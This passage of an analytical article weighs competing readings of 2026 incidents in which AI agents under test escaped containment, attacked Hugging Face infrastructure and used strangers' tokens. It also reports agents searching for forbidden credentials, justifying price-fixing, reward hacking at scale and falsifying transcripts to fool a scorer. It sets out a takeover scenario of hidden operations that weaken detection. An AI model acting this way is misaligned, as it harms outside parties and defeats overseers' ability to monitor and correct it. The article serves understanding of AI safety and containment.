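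Anthropic considers the 2026 incidents more severe examples of misalignment it had already seen. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for credentials it was not supposed to have. Anthropic thinks such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also tested its product safeguards and found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents, and the automatic checks in its coding tool would have blocked two of them.

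### A failure of containment

McKerchar considers the Hugging Face case "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases. Authorizing an agent to attack one target does not confine it to that target, so he advises operators to assume that it can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their controls prevent it. The SANS writer also called OpenAI's case a classic containment failure, but did so before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports.

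This reading is the most useful for someone who has to run agents next week. It doesn't require knowing what a model believes, and stronger isolation would have kept both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases from affecting outsiders.

It fits AISI's case less well, because the sandbox there held. The agents acted against strangers through internet access that AISI had chosen to give them. AISI could have restricted that access further, but many useful agents need to write to outside services, so their operators have to rely partly on how the agents behave. Containment is also hard to maintain against a capable agent. OpenAI's rebuilt package store kept agents off the internet for less than two days.

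McKerchar regards alignment, through a model's own training and instructions, as an extra layer of defence. He was encouraged that the more advanced models in Anthropic's cases seemed to behave better. Anthropic's later replays weaken that reason for optimism but don't affect his argument for better isolation.

### An outlier

OpenAI accepts that its models took actions that were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It describes the scenario as an outlier and attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

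This view has some merit. OpenAI can fix impossible tasks and shut down unauthorised message boards, and its models attacked infrastructure far less often when given the instructions used in its products. The exact sequence of events in July is unlikely to happen again.

But "rare" is hard to defend, because OpenAI's three factors were connected. If three independent things each happen in one run in 100, they will coincide in only one run in a million. Here, impossible tasks led agents to probe their surroundings, persistence gave them time to do it, and the probing led them to the message board, which other agents had created for the same reasons. Two of the three factors were also present in a large share of the main model's runs from the start, because 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent.

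Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. Agents had already used strangers' Hugging Face tokens in May, in work unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI admits that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, so agents will probably keep encountering broken tasks.

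Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the field had done this kind of testing for years. He thinks models are now capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems, and he expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety.

### A warning shot

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI, takes the most alarming view. Writing in a personal capacity, she called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical public example of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on long projects to defeat the scoring process. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

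In the scenario she later described, agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They would then draw in newer, more capable models as the company trained them. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of its future models, and governments might by then depend on those models too. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within about six months of late August 2026. Some readers misread this as a forecast of a takeover within six months.

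Cotra is concerned partly because the agents could already interfere with evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team examined, to fool the scorer. She worries that agents could use the same skill against human investigators. If they did, the public might never again see evidence as clear as it saw in July.

The main objection is that nothing in July suggested a lasting operation of that kind. The agents wanted to pass a test, made little effort to hide from people, and did not foresee that most of them would stop on July 12. "Halfway" also implies a scale that nobody has defined. Avoiding a determined search for months, while new models join and don't report the operation, might be much harder than anything the agents did at Hugging Face. In May, METR judged that agents were far from being able to keep an unauthorised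 operation running against a serious attempt to shut it down.

Cotra agrees that the agents weren't pursuing a long-term plan. She argues that they could have been stealthier if they had aimed at people instead of the scorer, and that the change from earlier cases was large enough that another change of that size would be dangerous. The evidence supports her on the size of the change, particularly in scale and cooperation. It gives much less support to the later steps of her argument, because they require agents to keep pursuing a shared aim after their assigned tasks have ended, and no investigator has reported seeing this.
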